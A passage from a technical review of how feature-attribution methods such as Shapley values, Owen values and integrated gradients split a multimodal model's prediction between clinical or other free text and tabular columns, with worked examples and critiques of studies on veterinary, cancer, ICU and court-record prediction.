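They first compared how the explanations ranked the features of each record, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Changing the language model made little difference, with average values between 0.69 and 0.75. Changing the combination method usually made a larger difference. The three versions of score averaging agreed with each other at 0.69 to 0.85, which is unsurprising because they contain the same two models. Most other pairs agreed much less. The lowest value was 0.18, between stacking and the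 columns-as-text model with the old masker, which differ in both model and masker. Among pairs where both used the new masker, the lowest value was 0.25.

Agreement between the two maskers was only 0.46, although they explained the same columns-as-text models on the same records. So changing the definition of an absent feature affected the rankings more than replacing BERT with another language model did.

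Burton and Al Moubayed next compared the modalities by subtracting, for each record, the importance of the median column from that of the median text feature. A text feature here is a whole field, such as a job description, with its token values summed. A positive result means the typical text field mattered more than the typical column.

| Setting | Text minus table, average over experiments |
|---|---|
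| Stacking | −0.06 |
| Score averaging, text weight 0.25 | −0.03 |
| Score averaging, text weight 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Score averaging, text weight 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Columns as text, old masker | 0.08 |
| Columns as text, new masker | 0.15 |

Score averaging comes close to providing a known correct answer, because the text model's weight is known. If the output is w times the text model plus 1 − w times the tabular model, the linearity axiom requires each token's value to be w times its value in the text model alone. This guarantees that the difference rises with the text model's weight. The steps in the table, 0.12 and 0.13, are nearly equal, as linearity predicts. The result shows that the code works, but it is weak evidence about a shared head, because score averaging has no cross-modal interaction to divide.

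Burton and Al Moubayed suggest that the columns score higher in stacking because they enter twice, once in the tabular model and again in the model that combines the predictions. Across the nine datasets, the choice of setting accounted for 26% to 63% of the variation in the text-minus-table difference, and the choice of language model accounted for 5% to 32%.

The masker can affect a single model more than the averages in the table suggest. For a BERT model that detects fake job postings, the median difference was 0.02 with the old masker and 0.69 with the new one. The new masker can also reduce the difference. In Burton and Al Moubayed's *Supplementary Information*, the difference falls from 0.51 to 0.28 for a DistilRoBERTa model on the film data.

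To compare the two maskers, Burton and Al Moubayed fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa four times on the job postings, changing only the random seed. They explained the same 1,000 records each time and trained a linear classifier to guess which of two models an explanation came from. If the classifier can only guess at random, the explanations are perfectly consistent and the score is 1. The new masker scored 0.853 and the old one 0.659, which correspond to the classifier guessing right about 57% and 67% of the time. The comparison used only one dataset and one language model. An explanation that ignored the model altogether would also score 1, so the score doesn't measure faithfulness.

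### Veterinary records

*Explainable text-tabular models for predicting mortality risk in companion animals* (Burton, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) applied the masker to records from British veterinary practices. The models predicted whether an animal would die within 28 days, using the vet's free-text narrative and columns such as age, breed, sex and past diagnoses. The team combined text and columns in the same five ways as before, first with BERT and then with PetBERT, a version of BERT further trained on 500 million tokens of veterinary notes. This gave ten models, and the team explained 1,000 records for each.

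The narrative and the animal's age were the two most important features overall. With PetBERT, the median difference in importance (narrative minus age) was −0.14, 0.13 and 0.42 as the text model's weight rose from 0.25 to 0.75. With BERT, it was −0.21, 0.04 and 0.19. The difference was higher with PetBERT in all five designs, so PetBERT's extra training appears to have moved importance towards the narrative. The best model was PetBERT with equal weights, which had an F1 score of 0.844, compared with 0.811 for PetBERT on the text features alone and 0.802 for the tabular model alone.

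The team treated breed and region as text because each had more than 30 different values, so a text total from this study would include two fields that most people would call columns. Some of the narrative's importance also comes from the information it contains about age. For the best model, the phrase that pushed hardest towards a prediction of death was "generally slowing down with age", followed by "his age".

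### How the number of players changes the share

The 70% share for the readmission patient came from treating the whole note and the whole table as two players. If the players are tokens and columns instead, the share can change even when the model and the record stay the same.

Suppose a model outputs 1 if all n tokens and one column are present, and 0 otherwise. In any order, the player that joins last changes the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. Each of the n + 1 players is equally likely to be last, so each gets 1/(n + 1), and the text gets n/(n + 1) in total, or 99% with 99 tokens. If the whole text is one player instead, the text and the column are equally likely to join last, so the text gets 50%.

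Having more tokens doesn't always give the text more credit, however. Suppose the output is 1 only if the column and at least one of the 99 tokens are present, as when a note repeats the same fact many times. The column gets the credit whenever at least one token joins before it, which happens in 99% of orders, so the text gets the remaining 1%.

| The output needs the column and | Text share, tokens as players | Text share, modalities as players |
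|---|---|---|
| all 99 tokens | 99% | 50% |
| any one of the 99 tokens | 1% | 50% |

These are extreme cases, but a smaller version can occur in the readmission model, where 0.90 logits of interaction depend on "lives alone" and the number of recent admissions. If the interaction needs both words, it is split equally among three players, and each gets 0.30. The text then gets 0.60 from the note on its own and 0.60 from the interaction, for a total of 1.20, so its share is 80% instead of 70%. If the tokeniser split the phrase into five fragments and the interaction needed all of them, the text would get five sixths of the interaction and its share would be 90%.

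A longer note does not by itself change the text's share of the attribution. A hundred extra words that never change the output receive zero attribution, by the null-player axiom. If the head adds the two modalities, the text total is the same for any number of players. The share shifts only when an effect needs features from both modalities, and it then depends on how many features from each modality the effect involves.

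### Owen values

Owen values, introduced by the game theorist Guillermo Owen in 1977, solve this by putting players into groups. They use the same averaging as Shapley values, but only over orders in which the members of each group join consecutively.

When the text is one group and the columns are another, either all the tokens join before the columns or all of them join after. In the example with 99 tokens and one column, the column joins last in half the orders and gets 0.5. A token joins last in the other half, so the tokens share the remaining 0.5 and each gets 1/198. The text share is again 50%, and every token still has its own value.

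With T for all tokens and C for all columns, a token's Owen value is the average of two Shapley values, one calculated with every column absent and one with every column present. Adding these up over all tokens gives:

text total = ½ [v(T) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(T ∪ C) − v(C)]

This is the Shapley value of the text as a single player. For the readmission patient it is ½ × 0.60 + ½ × 1.50 = 1.05, and it does not depend on how many fragments the tokeniser produces.

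Burton and Al Moubayed's software can calculate such values with SHAP's partition explainer, which arranges the players in a tree and divides the model's output branch by branch. The text part of the tree groups neighbouring tokens into words and then longer passages, while the table part groups correlated columns. The two parts join only at the top, so the output is always divided first between text and columns. The lower groupings affect each word's or column's share but not the total for either modality.

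The 50% is still a convention, because it treats the modalities as equals and depends on what counts as a modality. If an output needs a note, laboratory results and a medication list, the note gets 50% when the laboratory results and medications are counted together as the table, and 33% when each of the three is its own modality.

### Sampling error and cost

The readmission patient's 400 tokens and ten columns make 410 players, which can form 2^410 sets, too many for any computer to evaluate. The usual method instead draws random orders of the players and averages each player's contribution over them. A single order requires evaluating v 411 times. With 100 background rows per evaluation, that is about 41,000 predictions, or 4.1 million for 100 orders.

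With late fusion by concatenation, the text branch doesn't use the columns, so its output for a given masked note is the same for all 100 background rows. It has to run only 401 times per order, once for each version of the note, and the remaining computation is in the much smaller tabular branch and the head. This shortcut isn't possible when the columns are written out as text, because every background row then changes the language model's input.

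Even 100 orders can be too few. In the example where the output needs 99 tokens and one column, the column is last in one order out of 100. In a sample of 100 random orders, there is a 37% chance that the column never comes last, which makes the estimated text share 100%. With 100 orders, the standard error of the column's estimated value is 0.01, as large as the value itself. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so reducing it to 0.001 takes 10,000 orders.

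Chaudhary and colleagues test at most 800 sets of fields for each record, although 14 fields can form more than 16,000. They score each set by how close its class probabilities are to those for the full record. For each field, they subtract the average score of the sets without it from the average score of the sets with it. They call this difference a proxy for the Shapley value, because the exact formula weights sets by size. They then shift and rescale the differences so that the lowest is zero and the total is one. Shares calculated from these results are therefore not shares of the logit gap.

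If only the modality totals matter, the Owen formula takes much less computation because it needs only four values of v: nothing present, text only, columns only, and both. With 100 background rows, that takes 202 predictions, and the text branch runs only twice. The remaining sampling error comes from the choice of background patients. If the model's logit varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.8, an average over 100 patients has a standard error of 0.08, or about 5% of the 1.50 gap. Computing values for individual words still takes many more predictions. Burton and colleagues warn that the computation needed to combine SHAP with transformers could rule out large datasets or real-time use in clinics.

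### A concatenation model for cancer patients

Rugolon, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis*, applied SHAP to a network that uses late fusion by concatenation, the design that Burton and Al Moubayed didn't test. They used records from Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm to predict, one month ahead, whether a patient's cancer would spread. The records covered 743 patients with breast cancer, 387 with colon cancer, 870 with lung cancer and 1,890 with prostate cancer. The network has separate encoders for clinical notes, laboratory results, medications, and a "static" group of demographics and diagnoses. It had the best F1 score for every cancer except lung cancer, where a model using only the notes scored slightly higher.

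SHAP takes a flat list of numbers as input, so the team wrote each patient's data as one sequence. Infinity separates the modalities, and minus infinity separates repeated measurements. Each token position and time step counts as a feature. The notes ranked as the most important modality for colon and lung cancer, the static data for breast cancer, and the medications for prostate cancer.

Rugolon and colleagues don't specify how they combined the feature scores into a score for each modality. The method matters because the text branch receives up to 20 notes per patient, and these have far more token positions than there are laboratory or medication values in six monthly steps. The notes could rank high partly because they contain more players.

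To check the explanations, the team masked each patient's features step by step, from most to least important, in the opposite order, and at random. They replaced masked features with the symbol that each modality uses for missing data. For a laboratory test, this would be −1, which they assign when a patient did not have the test that month. Because this value appears in the training data, it has an advantage over an invented reference, but it means "not tested" rather than "an average result". They describe this masking only for the check, not for the SHAP calculation.

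If the ranking is faithful, masking the most important features first should change the output sooner. This happened for colon, lung and prostate cancer, but for breast cancer the output fell at about the same rate in both orders. Rugolon and colleagues conclude that the information for breast cancer is spread evenly over many features, and they call the explanations at least moderately faithful for all four cancers. But a ranking unrelated to the model would produce the same pattern, so this check gives little support for ranking the static data first for breast cancer. The curves also average over patients, so opposite changes in different patients can cancel out.

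Because the notes ranked so high for lung and colon cancer, the team deleted every sentence that mentioned metastasis or a tumour stage and tested the network again. The F1 score for colon cancer fell from 0.786 to 0.715, so the network had relied partly on such sentences. The F1 score for prostate cancer barely changed, from 0.845 to 0.841. No score changed for breast or lung cancer, and Rugolon and colleagues point out that the test patients' notes may have contained no such sentences.

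## Attribution at the point where the branches are joined

Computing attributions for 400 tokens takes many passes through the language model. Many studies avoid this by starting at the fused vector, which represents the readmission patient's whole record as 784 numbers, or units. They score each unit, then add up the scores in each slice, the block of units that one branch supplied. Here the first 768 scores add up to the text's slice sum, and the last 16 add up to the table's. The calculation is fast because only the head has to run, and it works even when the text vectors come from a stored file.

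### When slice sums are exact

The simplest head is a single linear layer, which multiplies each unit by a weight and adds the results. With w_t and w_c for the weights on the two slices and b for a constant:

z = w_t · t + w_c · c + b

The logit is a text term plus a table term plus a constant. If t′ and c′ are the reference values of the two slices, the gap between the record and the reference also has two separate parts:

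z − z′ = w_t · (t − t′) + w_c · (c − c′)

In integrated gradients, each unit's gradient equals its weight along the whole path, so the attributions for the text units sum to w_t · (t − t′). A unit's Shapley value is its weight times its change from the reference, because adding the unit changes the logit by that amount whichever other units are present. Replacing t with t′ in a removal test lowers the logit by w_t · (t − t′). With the same reference, all three methods therefore give the same total for text and the same total for tabular inputs.

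The attributions in the text's slice of the fused vector also have the same sum as the word attributions, provided that t′ is the text branch's output for the reference note. By completeness, the word attributions must add up to the change in the text term, however unevenly BERT responds along the path. Using an all-zero fused vector as the reference breaks this match, because probably no note produces that vector. Averaging over training patients preserves the match if the word attributions also use those patients' notes as references.

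### What a hidden layer changes

Most heads have at least one hidden layer, often with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Suppose the logit comes from one such unit, z = max(0, t + c − 2), where t and c are now single numbers. The reference is (0, 0) and the record is (2, 1), so the logit rises from 0 to 1. The three methods now disagree:

| Method | Text | Table |
|---|---|---|
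| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Shapley values | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Removal of one modality | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With integrated gradients, the unit is inactive for the first two thirds of the path. Both gradients are 1 for the last third, and the text gets more attribution because it changes twice as much. With Shapley values, neither modality can activate the unit alone, so they split the attribution evenly. Removing either modality deactivates the unit and lowers the logit by 1.00.

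The slice sum may also differ from the sum of the word attributions. A straight path through the fused vector moves both slices at the same rate, which gave the 50% split in the earlier t × a example. A straight path through the token embeddings can move the text branch late, which gave text 75%. Slice sums avoid that unevenness, but they measure something slightly different, because they attribute the prediction to the fused vector instead of the token embeddings.

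A hidden layer doesn't always cause disagreement. A hidden unit that takes input from only one slice adds no interaction, and a ReLU unit that stays active for every mixture of reference and record behaves like a linear one. Whether a ReLU unit stays active depends on the record, so the same head can be additive for one patient and not for another.

*Multimodal Cross-Attention Deep Learning for Explainable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues, 2026) offers limited evidence that attribution methods can agree in practice. The study used brain scans and clinical variables, with no text, and ranked seven of the clinical variables by SHAP and by integrated gradients. The rank correlation between the two methods was 0.94 in the development cohort and 0.96 in an external one. But the rankings only cover columns within one branch, so they don't show whether the methods agree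 on how to split attribution between branches.

### Logits and probabilities

Even a linear head stops being additive when the output is a probability. Suppose the text adds 6 logits and the table adds 2, which is a 75/25 split. Let the reference have a logit of 0, or a probability of 50%. With the note and the table as the two players, the Shapley calculation for the probability is:

- If the text joins first, the probability rises from 50.0% to 99.8%, a gain of 49.8 points. If it joins second, the probability rises from 88.1% to almost 100%, a gain of 11.9 points. The average is 30.8.
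- If the table joins first, it adds 38.1 points. If it joins second, it adds only 0.2. The average is 19.1.

The text's share is 30.8 out of 49.9, or about 62%. The head contains no interaction between the modalities, but the logistic function creates one because a probability can't exceed 100%, which leaves the modality added second little room to raise it.

The result also depends on where the reference lies. With a reference logit of −4, a probability of about 2%, the same two terms give a different split:

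| Text share | Logit | Probability, reference at 50% | Probability, reference at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on the fused vector | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shapley values | 75% | 62% | 90% |
| Removal (drops divided by their sum) | 75% | 98% | 90% |

Integrated gradients still gives a 75% share here because the factor p(1 − p) multiplies both terms equally at every step. This holds only when the head is linear and the path through the fused vector is straight. For the other two methods, a share means little unless the analyst also reports the output scale and the reference probability.

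### Models that split by construction

Score averaging avoids the problem. Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025), in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, trained one complete model on clinical notes and another on 48 hours of vital signs, which are time series and not a single table row. A logistic regression adds the two models' logits with learned weights:

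z = b + w_notes × z_notes + w_vitals × z_vitals

The notes contribute w_notes × z_notes, and their share is the absolute value of that contribution divided by the sum of the absolute values of both branches' contributions. The split is exact because the formula has no interaction term to divide between the branches. Averaging probabilities instead of logits also gives an exact split, but the contributions are then measured in probability.

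Even this model needs a reference value from which to measure each branch's contribution. Bakumenko and colleagues standardise the branch logits, so zero represents the average validation patient. Suppose a patient's logits are −3 from the notes and −1 from the vital signs, and both weights are 1. Measured from a logit of zero, the notes' share is 75%. If the validation averages are −2.5 for the notes and −2 for the vital signs, and both standard deviations are 1, the standardised values are −0.5 and +1, and the notes' share is 33%.

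The additive design did not reduce accuracy in this study. Measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare outcomes, logistic regression scored 0.565 and plain averaging 0.562, while four nonlinear ways of combining the same two predictions scored between 0.480 and 0.535. A network that joins the branches earlier could still learn useful combinations of words and vital signs, because it receives more information than two finished predictions.

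An exact split still doesn't measure how useful a modality is. The median share was 37% for the notes and 63% for the vital signs, yet the notes model scored higher on its own (0.526 against 0.485). When Bakumenko and colleagues simulated missing data, losing the notes lowered the score by 0.109 and losing the vital signs lowered it by 0.092. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the study doesn't show that the notes matter more, but it also doesn't support reading 63% as the vital signs' contribution to the model's accuracy.

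The study also applies integrated gradients to each branch, but it attributes the branch's probability and uses a different reference, such as padding for the notes. The word scores therefore don't add up to the notes' contribution. They would if the team attributed the notes model's logit, used the same reference at both levels, and multiplied the word scores by the notes' weight.

### Units without a fixed meaning

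Slice sums don't show which words raised the risk. The units behind them also have no fixed identity, so the sum of their absolute contributions can change even when the model's predictions don't. Suppose two text units contribute +1 and −1 logits, for a signed total of 0 and an absolute total of 2. An engineer could rotate the text vector before the join and change the head's weights to undo the rotation. The predictions and the signed total would stay the same, but both contributions could now be 0, which would reduce the absolute total from 2 to 0.

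Absolute totals also tend to grow with the number of units in a slice. If each of 768 text units contributes 0.01 logits with random signs, the contributions nearly cancel, but their absolute values sum to 7.68. If each of the 16 table units contributes +0.05, both their signed and absolute totals are 0.80. The text would then get 91% of the absolute total while hardly moving the prediction. Rescaling a branch's output is less of a concern. If the text units double and their weights halve, the attributions don't change, although the weights or gradients alone would be misleading.

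Dividing a branch's total attribution by its width doesn't solve the problem. If an engineer duplicates every text unit and halves the outgoing weights, the model's predictions and the text branch's total attribution stay the same, but the average per unit falls by half.

*Deep Multimodal Wearable Sensor Fusion for Detection of Body-Focused Repetitive Behaviors* (2026) reports both kinds of number for a network that uses wrist-sensor data, without text, to recognise gestures such as hair pulling and skin picking. The network's fused vector has 4,800 units, and its head has two hidden layers. The study applies Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, to the logit of the predicted class.

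| Slice | Units | Sum of absolute values | Average per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance sensors, over time | 1,536 | 12.72 | 0.0083 |
| Motion sensors, over time | 1,536 | 10.34 | 0.0067 |
| Heat sensors, over time | 1,536 | 1.68 | 0.0011 |
| Heat sensors, summary statistics | 64 | 0.79 | 0.0124 |
| Motion sensors, summary statistics | 64 | 0.73 | 0.0114 |
| Demographics and body measurements | 64 | 0.36 | 0.0057 |

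The distance sensors rank first by sum and third by average, while the heat statistics rank fourth by sum and first by average. Comparing sums is fairly safe among the three slices with 1,536 units, which come from the same kind of final layer, but not between a wide slice and a narrow one.

The study interprets the averages as showing that a few summary statistics each carry a lot of weight, but the averages are per hidden unit, not per statistic. The network turns the 33 heat statistics into 64 units and the 156 motion statistics into another 64. The two averages are nearly equal per unit. Dividing each group's total by its number of statistics instead gives 0.024 for heat and 0.005 for motion, a ratio of about five to one.

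The slices also don't separate the information by source, since the motion and heat sensors each supply two. Adding each sensor type's two slices gives 11.07 for motion and 2.47 for heat. But when the team trained models on one sensor type plus demographics, the motion and heat models did almost equally well, with F1 scores of 0.484 and 0.470 on the nine-class task, so a low total in the joint model doesn't mean that a sensor carries little information.

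### Passing the credit back to columns and words

A second stage can recover the original features. *Feature importance to explain multimodal prediction models. A clinical use case* (van de Beld, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) does this for a network that predicts death within 30 days of hip fracture surgery. The network uses X-rays, vital signs, medications and 76 table columns, but no text. Four branches supply 16 units each, and 17 medication indicators enter directly, so the slices are almost equally wide. They feed into a hidden layer of 64 units, followed by a logistic output.

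The first stage computes Shapley values for the 81 units and adds them up by slice. The second passes the table's credit back to its columns with a modified chain rule. With φ_j for the credit of hidden unit j, h_j − h_j′ for the unit's change from the reference, and φ_ij for the part of that change due to column i, the usual form of the rule is:

φ_i = Σ_j φ_ij × φ_j / (h_j − h_j′)

Suppose a unit rises by 2, of which age accounts for 1.5 and sodium for 0.5, and the unit's attribution in the head is 0.40 logits. Age then receives 0.30 logits and sodium 0.10, and the procedure repeats for every unit. The result is the exact Shapley value for the whole model if the head is linear, because φ_j / (h_j − h_j′) is then the unit's weight, but it is an approximation if the head has a hidden layer.

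The division can also be unstable. If age raises a unit by 5 and sodium lowers it by 4.9, the unit changes by only 0.1. A credit of 0.02 logits for the unit is then split into +1.00 for age and −0.98 for sodium. The sum is still right, but the two large numbers are not very informative about either column.

The same rule could be used to score individual words in a text classifier. The analyst would hold each ratio φ_j / (h_j − h_j′) fixed, use the ratios as weights to sum the 768 text units, and run integrated gradients on that sum with the tokens as inputs. The word scores would add up to the text's slice sum, and the analyst would need one run instead of 768. Van de Beld and colleagues applied the second stage only to table columns.

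In the study, the table received 70.3% of the attribution on average, the vital signs 10.4%, the chest X-rays 7.3%, the hip X-rays 7.0% and the medications 5.0%. But models trained on only the vital signs or one type of X-ray did no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.50. The full model scored 0.78, the same as the table alone. About a quarter of the attribution therefore went to three inputs that didn't visibly improve accuracy. These inputs may still have shifted individual predictions, and shifts in opposite directions don't cancel out because the study averages absolute contributions.

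These contributions are changes in predicted probability. For one patient with a predicted risk of 80.7%, the table added 46 percentage points, including 8 from needing help to get out of bed. The starting point was the average prediction of 36.2%, although only 7.8% of the patients died, probably because training gave deaths extra weight. As the 6-and-2 example shows, a different starting probability could change the split between text and table even if each modality's effect on the logit stayed the same.

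### When the branches don't keep separate slices

An analyst can sum attributions over each branch's slice because concatenation keeps the branches' outputs side by side. Brima and colleagues compared concatenation with cross-attention, using the same encoder designs and type of head. Concatenation produced 192 units, 128 from the scan and 64 from the clinical variables. Cross-attention produced 64 units that each mixed both modalities, so no slice belonged to only one. With cross-attention, an analyst would have to attribute the prediction to the branch outputs before they are mixed, or to the original inputs.

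The SHAP values of the clinical variables differed between the two models for the same example patients. Brima and colleagues conclude that the fusion method changes each variable's contribution. That is plausible, but they show it only for individual cases, and the two networks were trained separately. Two concatenation networks trained with different random seeds might also have produced different SHAP values.

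The two designs also combine the scan and clinical data in similar ways. In the cross-attention model, the scan attends to a single vector that represents all the clinical variables. Attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight on this vector is always 1, whatever the scan shows. The layer therefore adds a transformed clinical vector to a transformed scan vector and normalises the result. The first layer of the concatenation head also adds a weighted scan vector to a weighted clinical vector. Because the attention weight doesn't adapt to the scan, any difference in the explanations must come from the normalisation, the smaller width or the training.

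Neither design was consistently more accurate. On the three-class diagnosis, cross-attention had a higher AUROC than concatenation in the development cohort (0.855 versus 0.850) but a lower one in the external cohort (0.874 versus 0.909).

### Court records: attribution and ablation side by side

*From Arraignment to Resolution* (Rosen and Culotta, 2026) is a rare study that uses both real text and structured fields and measures their importance in two ways. Its data cover 2,533 criminal cases from a mid-sized US city, comprising 19,459 proceedings. After each proceeding, the model predicts which of 20 outcomes will occur at the next one, such as a guilty plea or the setting of bond.

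A frozen BERT model turns the clerk's note for each proceeding into 768 numbers. The network concatenates these with the structured fields, including the current charges, the defendant's earlier charges and the outcomes of the preceding proceeding ("prior labels" in the study). A linear layer, normalisation and a ReLU reduce the result to 896 numbers. A four-layer transformer then combines the current proceeding with all earlier ones. Because the head is a deep network, different attribution methods may disagree.

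The model reached a micro-F1 of .5715, which pools all 20 outcomes into one score. That figure assumes the model is given the number of outcomes to select; with an ordinary 50% threshold, it was .5213. A recurrent network with the same inputs reached .5886, but the difference was within the variation between test folds.

Rosen and Culotta then applied integrated gradients to the inputs of the linear layer, in eleven groups. The last column below shows each group's total divided by its number of units.

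| Input group | Units | Mean attribution magnitude | Per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's note | 768 | 110.66 | 0.14 |
| Current charges | 192 | 41.97 | 0.22 |
| Prior charges | 192 | 18.77 | 0.10 |
| Prior labels | 96 | 9.55 | 0.10 |
| Court section | 32 | 4.05 | 0.13 |
| Defendant | 32 | 3.60 | 0.11 |
| Total bond | 9 | 1.19 | 0.13 |
| Month and year | varies | 1.12 | – |
| Original bond | 9 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
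| Court type | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Number of prior cases | 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The value of 110.66 is probably a sum of absolute values over many units, and perhaps over several proceedings. It can't be the text's part of one probability, which can change by at most 1, and it is far too large for a plausible change in one logit. Rosen and Culotta don't state the summing rule, the reference, or whether they attributed logits or probabilities. The note's 57% of the total magnitude is therefore not a share of any prediction.

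They warn that the magnitudes depend on width and that the text can't be compared directly with single numbers. The effect of width appears to be large. If we leave out the month and year, whose width depends on the data, the note supplies 58% of the units and receives 58% of the attribution. Per unit, the note ranks behind the court type, the number of prior cases and the current charges. But this ranking isn't reliable either, because each bond amount is encoded as nine positions with a single 1, so only that position could receive any attribution against an all-zero reference.

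The study also reports standardised scores. Scores that compare the eleven groups within one outcome keep the groups in the same order, so they don't correct for width. Scores that compare one group across outcomes avoid this problem because the group's width stays the same. They show, for example, that the note's attribution is highest for guilty pleas and lowest for release without bail.

Another test in the study suggests that width distorts the ranking. When Rosen and Culotta replaced one value at a time, changing the number of prior cases moved the predictions more than changing the defendant's age or race. Yet the number of prior cases ranks last by raw magnitude, which is about an eighth of the defendant group's, and that group includes age and race. The comparison is loose because they never replaced the whole defendant group at once.

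They also measured how far the score falls without some of the inputs, a test called ablation:

| Inputs removed | Micro-F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | .5715 | – |
| Clerk's note | .5335 | −.0380 |
| Demographics | .5682 | −.0033 |
| Prior labels | .5689 | −.0026 |
| Clerk's note and prior labels | .5096 | −.0619 |

Removing the prior labels hardly affects performance while the note is present. Once the note is gone, removing them lowers performance by another .0239, about nine times the drop with the note present. This is probably because Rosen and Culotta extracted the labels from the clerks' notes with a set of text patterns. With the notes available, the transformer can already find most of what the labels record.

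The first ablation removes the BERT vector but not all the information that began as text, because the prior labels in the structured fields come from earlier notes. The .0380 therefore measures what the notes add beyond those labels, and the .0619 is closer to the value of everything the clerks wrote. Attribution has the same ambiguity, because the 9.55 for prior labels counts towards the table even though the clerks first recorded that information as text.

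Rosen and Culotta don't say whether they retrained the model for each ablation. If they did, the drops measure how much worse a new model performs without the input. If they didn't, the drops measure how much the existing model depends on the input, combined with the effect of giving it incomplete records that it wasn't trained on.

They conclude that integrated gradients and ablation independently identify the note as the dominant input. The ablation supports the note's dominance among the inputs it tested. The drop from ablating the note is more than ten times the drop for demographics or prior labels, and about three times the full model's standard deviation across folds. The attribution is weaker evidence than it seems, because the note's slice has 58% of the units and could easily have ranked first for its width alone. The results also show agreement only on the top input, because the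 study reports no ablation of current or prior charges, which rank second and third by attribution, and the drops for demographics and prior labels are too small to rank.

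## From feature scores to a total for each modality

A modality share depends heavily on how an analyst combines the scores of individual tokens and columns into one total per modality. Suppose a short note has four tokens with scores of +0.4, −0.3, +0.3 and −0.2 logits, and the table has two columns with scores of +0.3 and +0.1:

| Combining rule | Text | Table | Text share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% |
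| Sum of absolute values | 1.2 | 0.4 | 75% |
| Mean absolute value per feature | 0.3 | 0.2 | 60% |

The signed sum measures a modality's net effect. For the words, it is 0.2 of the 0.6 logits by which the prediction exceeds the reference. The sum of absolute values measures how much the features moved the prediction in either direction, so tokens that lowered the risk count as much as tokens that raised it. The mean absolute value can be used to compare a typical token with a typical column.

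A doctor who wants to know how the note changed a patient's predicted risk needs the signed sum. A developer looking for a branch that the model doesn't use may prefer the sum of absolute values, because strong positive and negative effects can cancel to give a signed total near zero.

### When scores cancel

Of the three rules, only the signed sum preserves completeness, but its shares make sense only if both totals have the same sign. Suppose the text total is +1.0 and the column total is −0.9. These sum to 0.1, so the text's share is 1,000% and the columns' share is −900%. If the column total were −1.1 instead, the text's share would be −1,000%, even though the text total is still +1.0.

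*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on video, audio and text, omits the shares whenever a modality has a negative value, as happened for seven of its ten models. On synthetic data, Gemini 2.0 had values of 0.07 for video, −0.24 for audio and 0.25 for text, which would give text a share of about 310%. These values measure contributions to accuracy, but dividing contributions to a single prediction by their total causes the same problem.

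One remedy is to take the absolute value of each modality total before dividing, as Bakumenko and colleagues did for notes and vital signs. Totals of +1.0 and −0.9 then give the text 53%. This share is stable, but it no longer shows that the columns lowered the risk. *ShapKO* (2026) instead shifts the modality values until none is negative and then scales them to add up to 1. If the shift subtracts the lowest value, the lower of two modalities always gets 0% and the other 100%. *ShapKO* uses the results to decide how often to hide each modality during training, so they don't need to describe a prediction.

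Scores also cancel within a modality. In the opening example, about 390 words of the readmission patient's note had a combined score of +0.10. That could happen if 200 of them scored +0.01 and 190 scored −0.01. Their absolute values add up to 3.90, which would raise the text's share from 70% to about 87%, assuming the seven minor columns each score zero. The extra 17 points would come entirely from words that barely affected the prediction.

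*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) shows how large such contributions can be. Katakam generated tables with 20 numeric columns, 14 or 15 of them pure noise, and trained a network to predict one of three classes. SHAP gave the noise columns 16% of the absolute attribution on a linear task, 41% on a nonlinear one and 50% on one built from interactions. Integrated gradients gave them 25%, 45% and 53%.

These percentages aren't necessarily errors in the attribution methods. The networks fitted their training data perfectly, so they may have learned to respond to the noise. Katakam also took the correct attributions from the formula that generated the labels, not from the networks. Either way, a modality can have a large absolute total without containing any information about the outcome.

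Taking absolute values can't recover effects that cancel inside a single score. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that an influential variable can have a Shapley value of zero if its effects in different sets of players cancel. For example, a column might raise the logit by 1 when the note is absent and lower it by 1 when the note is present. If the note and the column are the only players, the column's Shapley value is zero.

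### Totals and averages per feature

Averaging within each modality is meant to keep a long text from dominating a few columns. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, report both kinds of share for models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos, treating each whole word and each whole video frame as a player.

Summing absolute scores and averaging them per feature can rank the inputs differently. For FrozenBiLM on questions about first-person videos, the answer options had 58% of the absolute total, the question 33% and the video 9%. Per feature, the question had 46%, the video 31% and the answer options 23%.

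Averages still depend on length. If the four-token note above gains four filler words that score zero, the text's share of the absolute total stays at 75%, but its share based on averages falls from 60% to 43%. Absolute totals depend on how the tokeniser splits words. If it splits the +0.4 token into fragments that score +0.6 and −0.2, the text's share of the absolute total rises from 75% to 80%. The signed share stays at 33% in both cases.

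The choice can also affect a model's accuracy if the model uses attributions to make predictions. In *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition*, Alihodzic and Skopljakovic Hubljar (2026) trained seven tree models on different combinations of text, voice and face data. For each record, they weighted the seven predictions by the size of each model's SHAP values. The models had between 512 and 2,048 input features.

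With mean or median absolute values, the seven weights were nearly equal, and the F1 scores were 0.567 and 0.568. With sums, the model that used all three modalities received most of the weight, and the score rose to 0.596, matching a single tree model trained on all the features. Sums favour the model with the most features, and here that model also had the most information, so the higher score doesn't show that sums measure importance better.

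### Averaging over patients and classes

Studies often report one share for a whole dataset, which requires choosing whether to average each modality's signed totals or their absolute values. Suppose the text total is +2.0 for one patient and −2.0 for another, and the column total is +0.5 for both. The signed text totals average to zero, so the text's share is 0%. With absolute values, its share is 80%.

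The text's average share also depends on whether we divide before or after combining patients. Suppose one patient has absolute totals of 3.6 for the text and 0.4 for the columns, so the text's share is 90%, and another has 0.1 and 0.9, so it is 10%. The average of the two shares is 50%, but adding up the totals first gives the text 3.7 out of 5.0, or 74%. Averaging the shares counts every patient equally, while pooling the totals gives more weight to patients with larger absolute totals.

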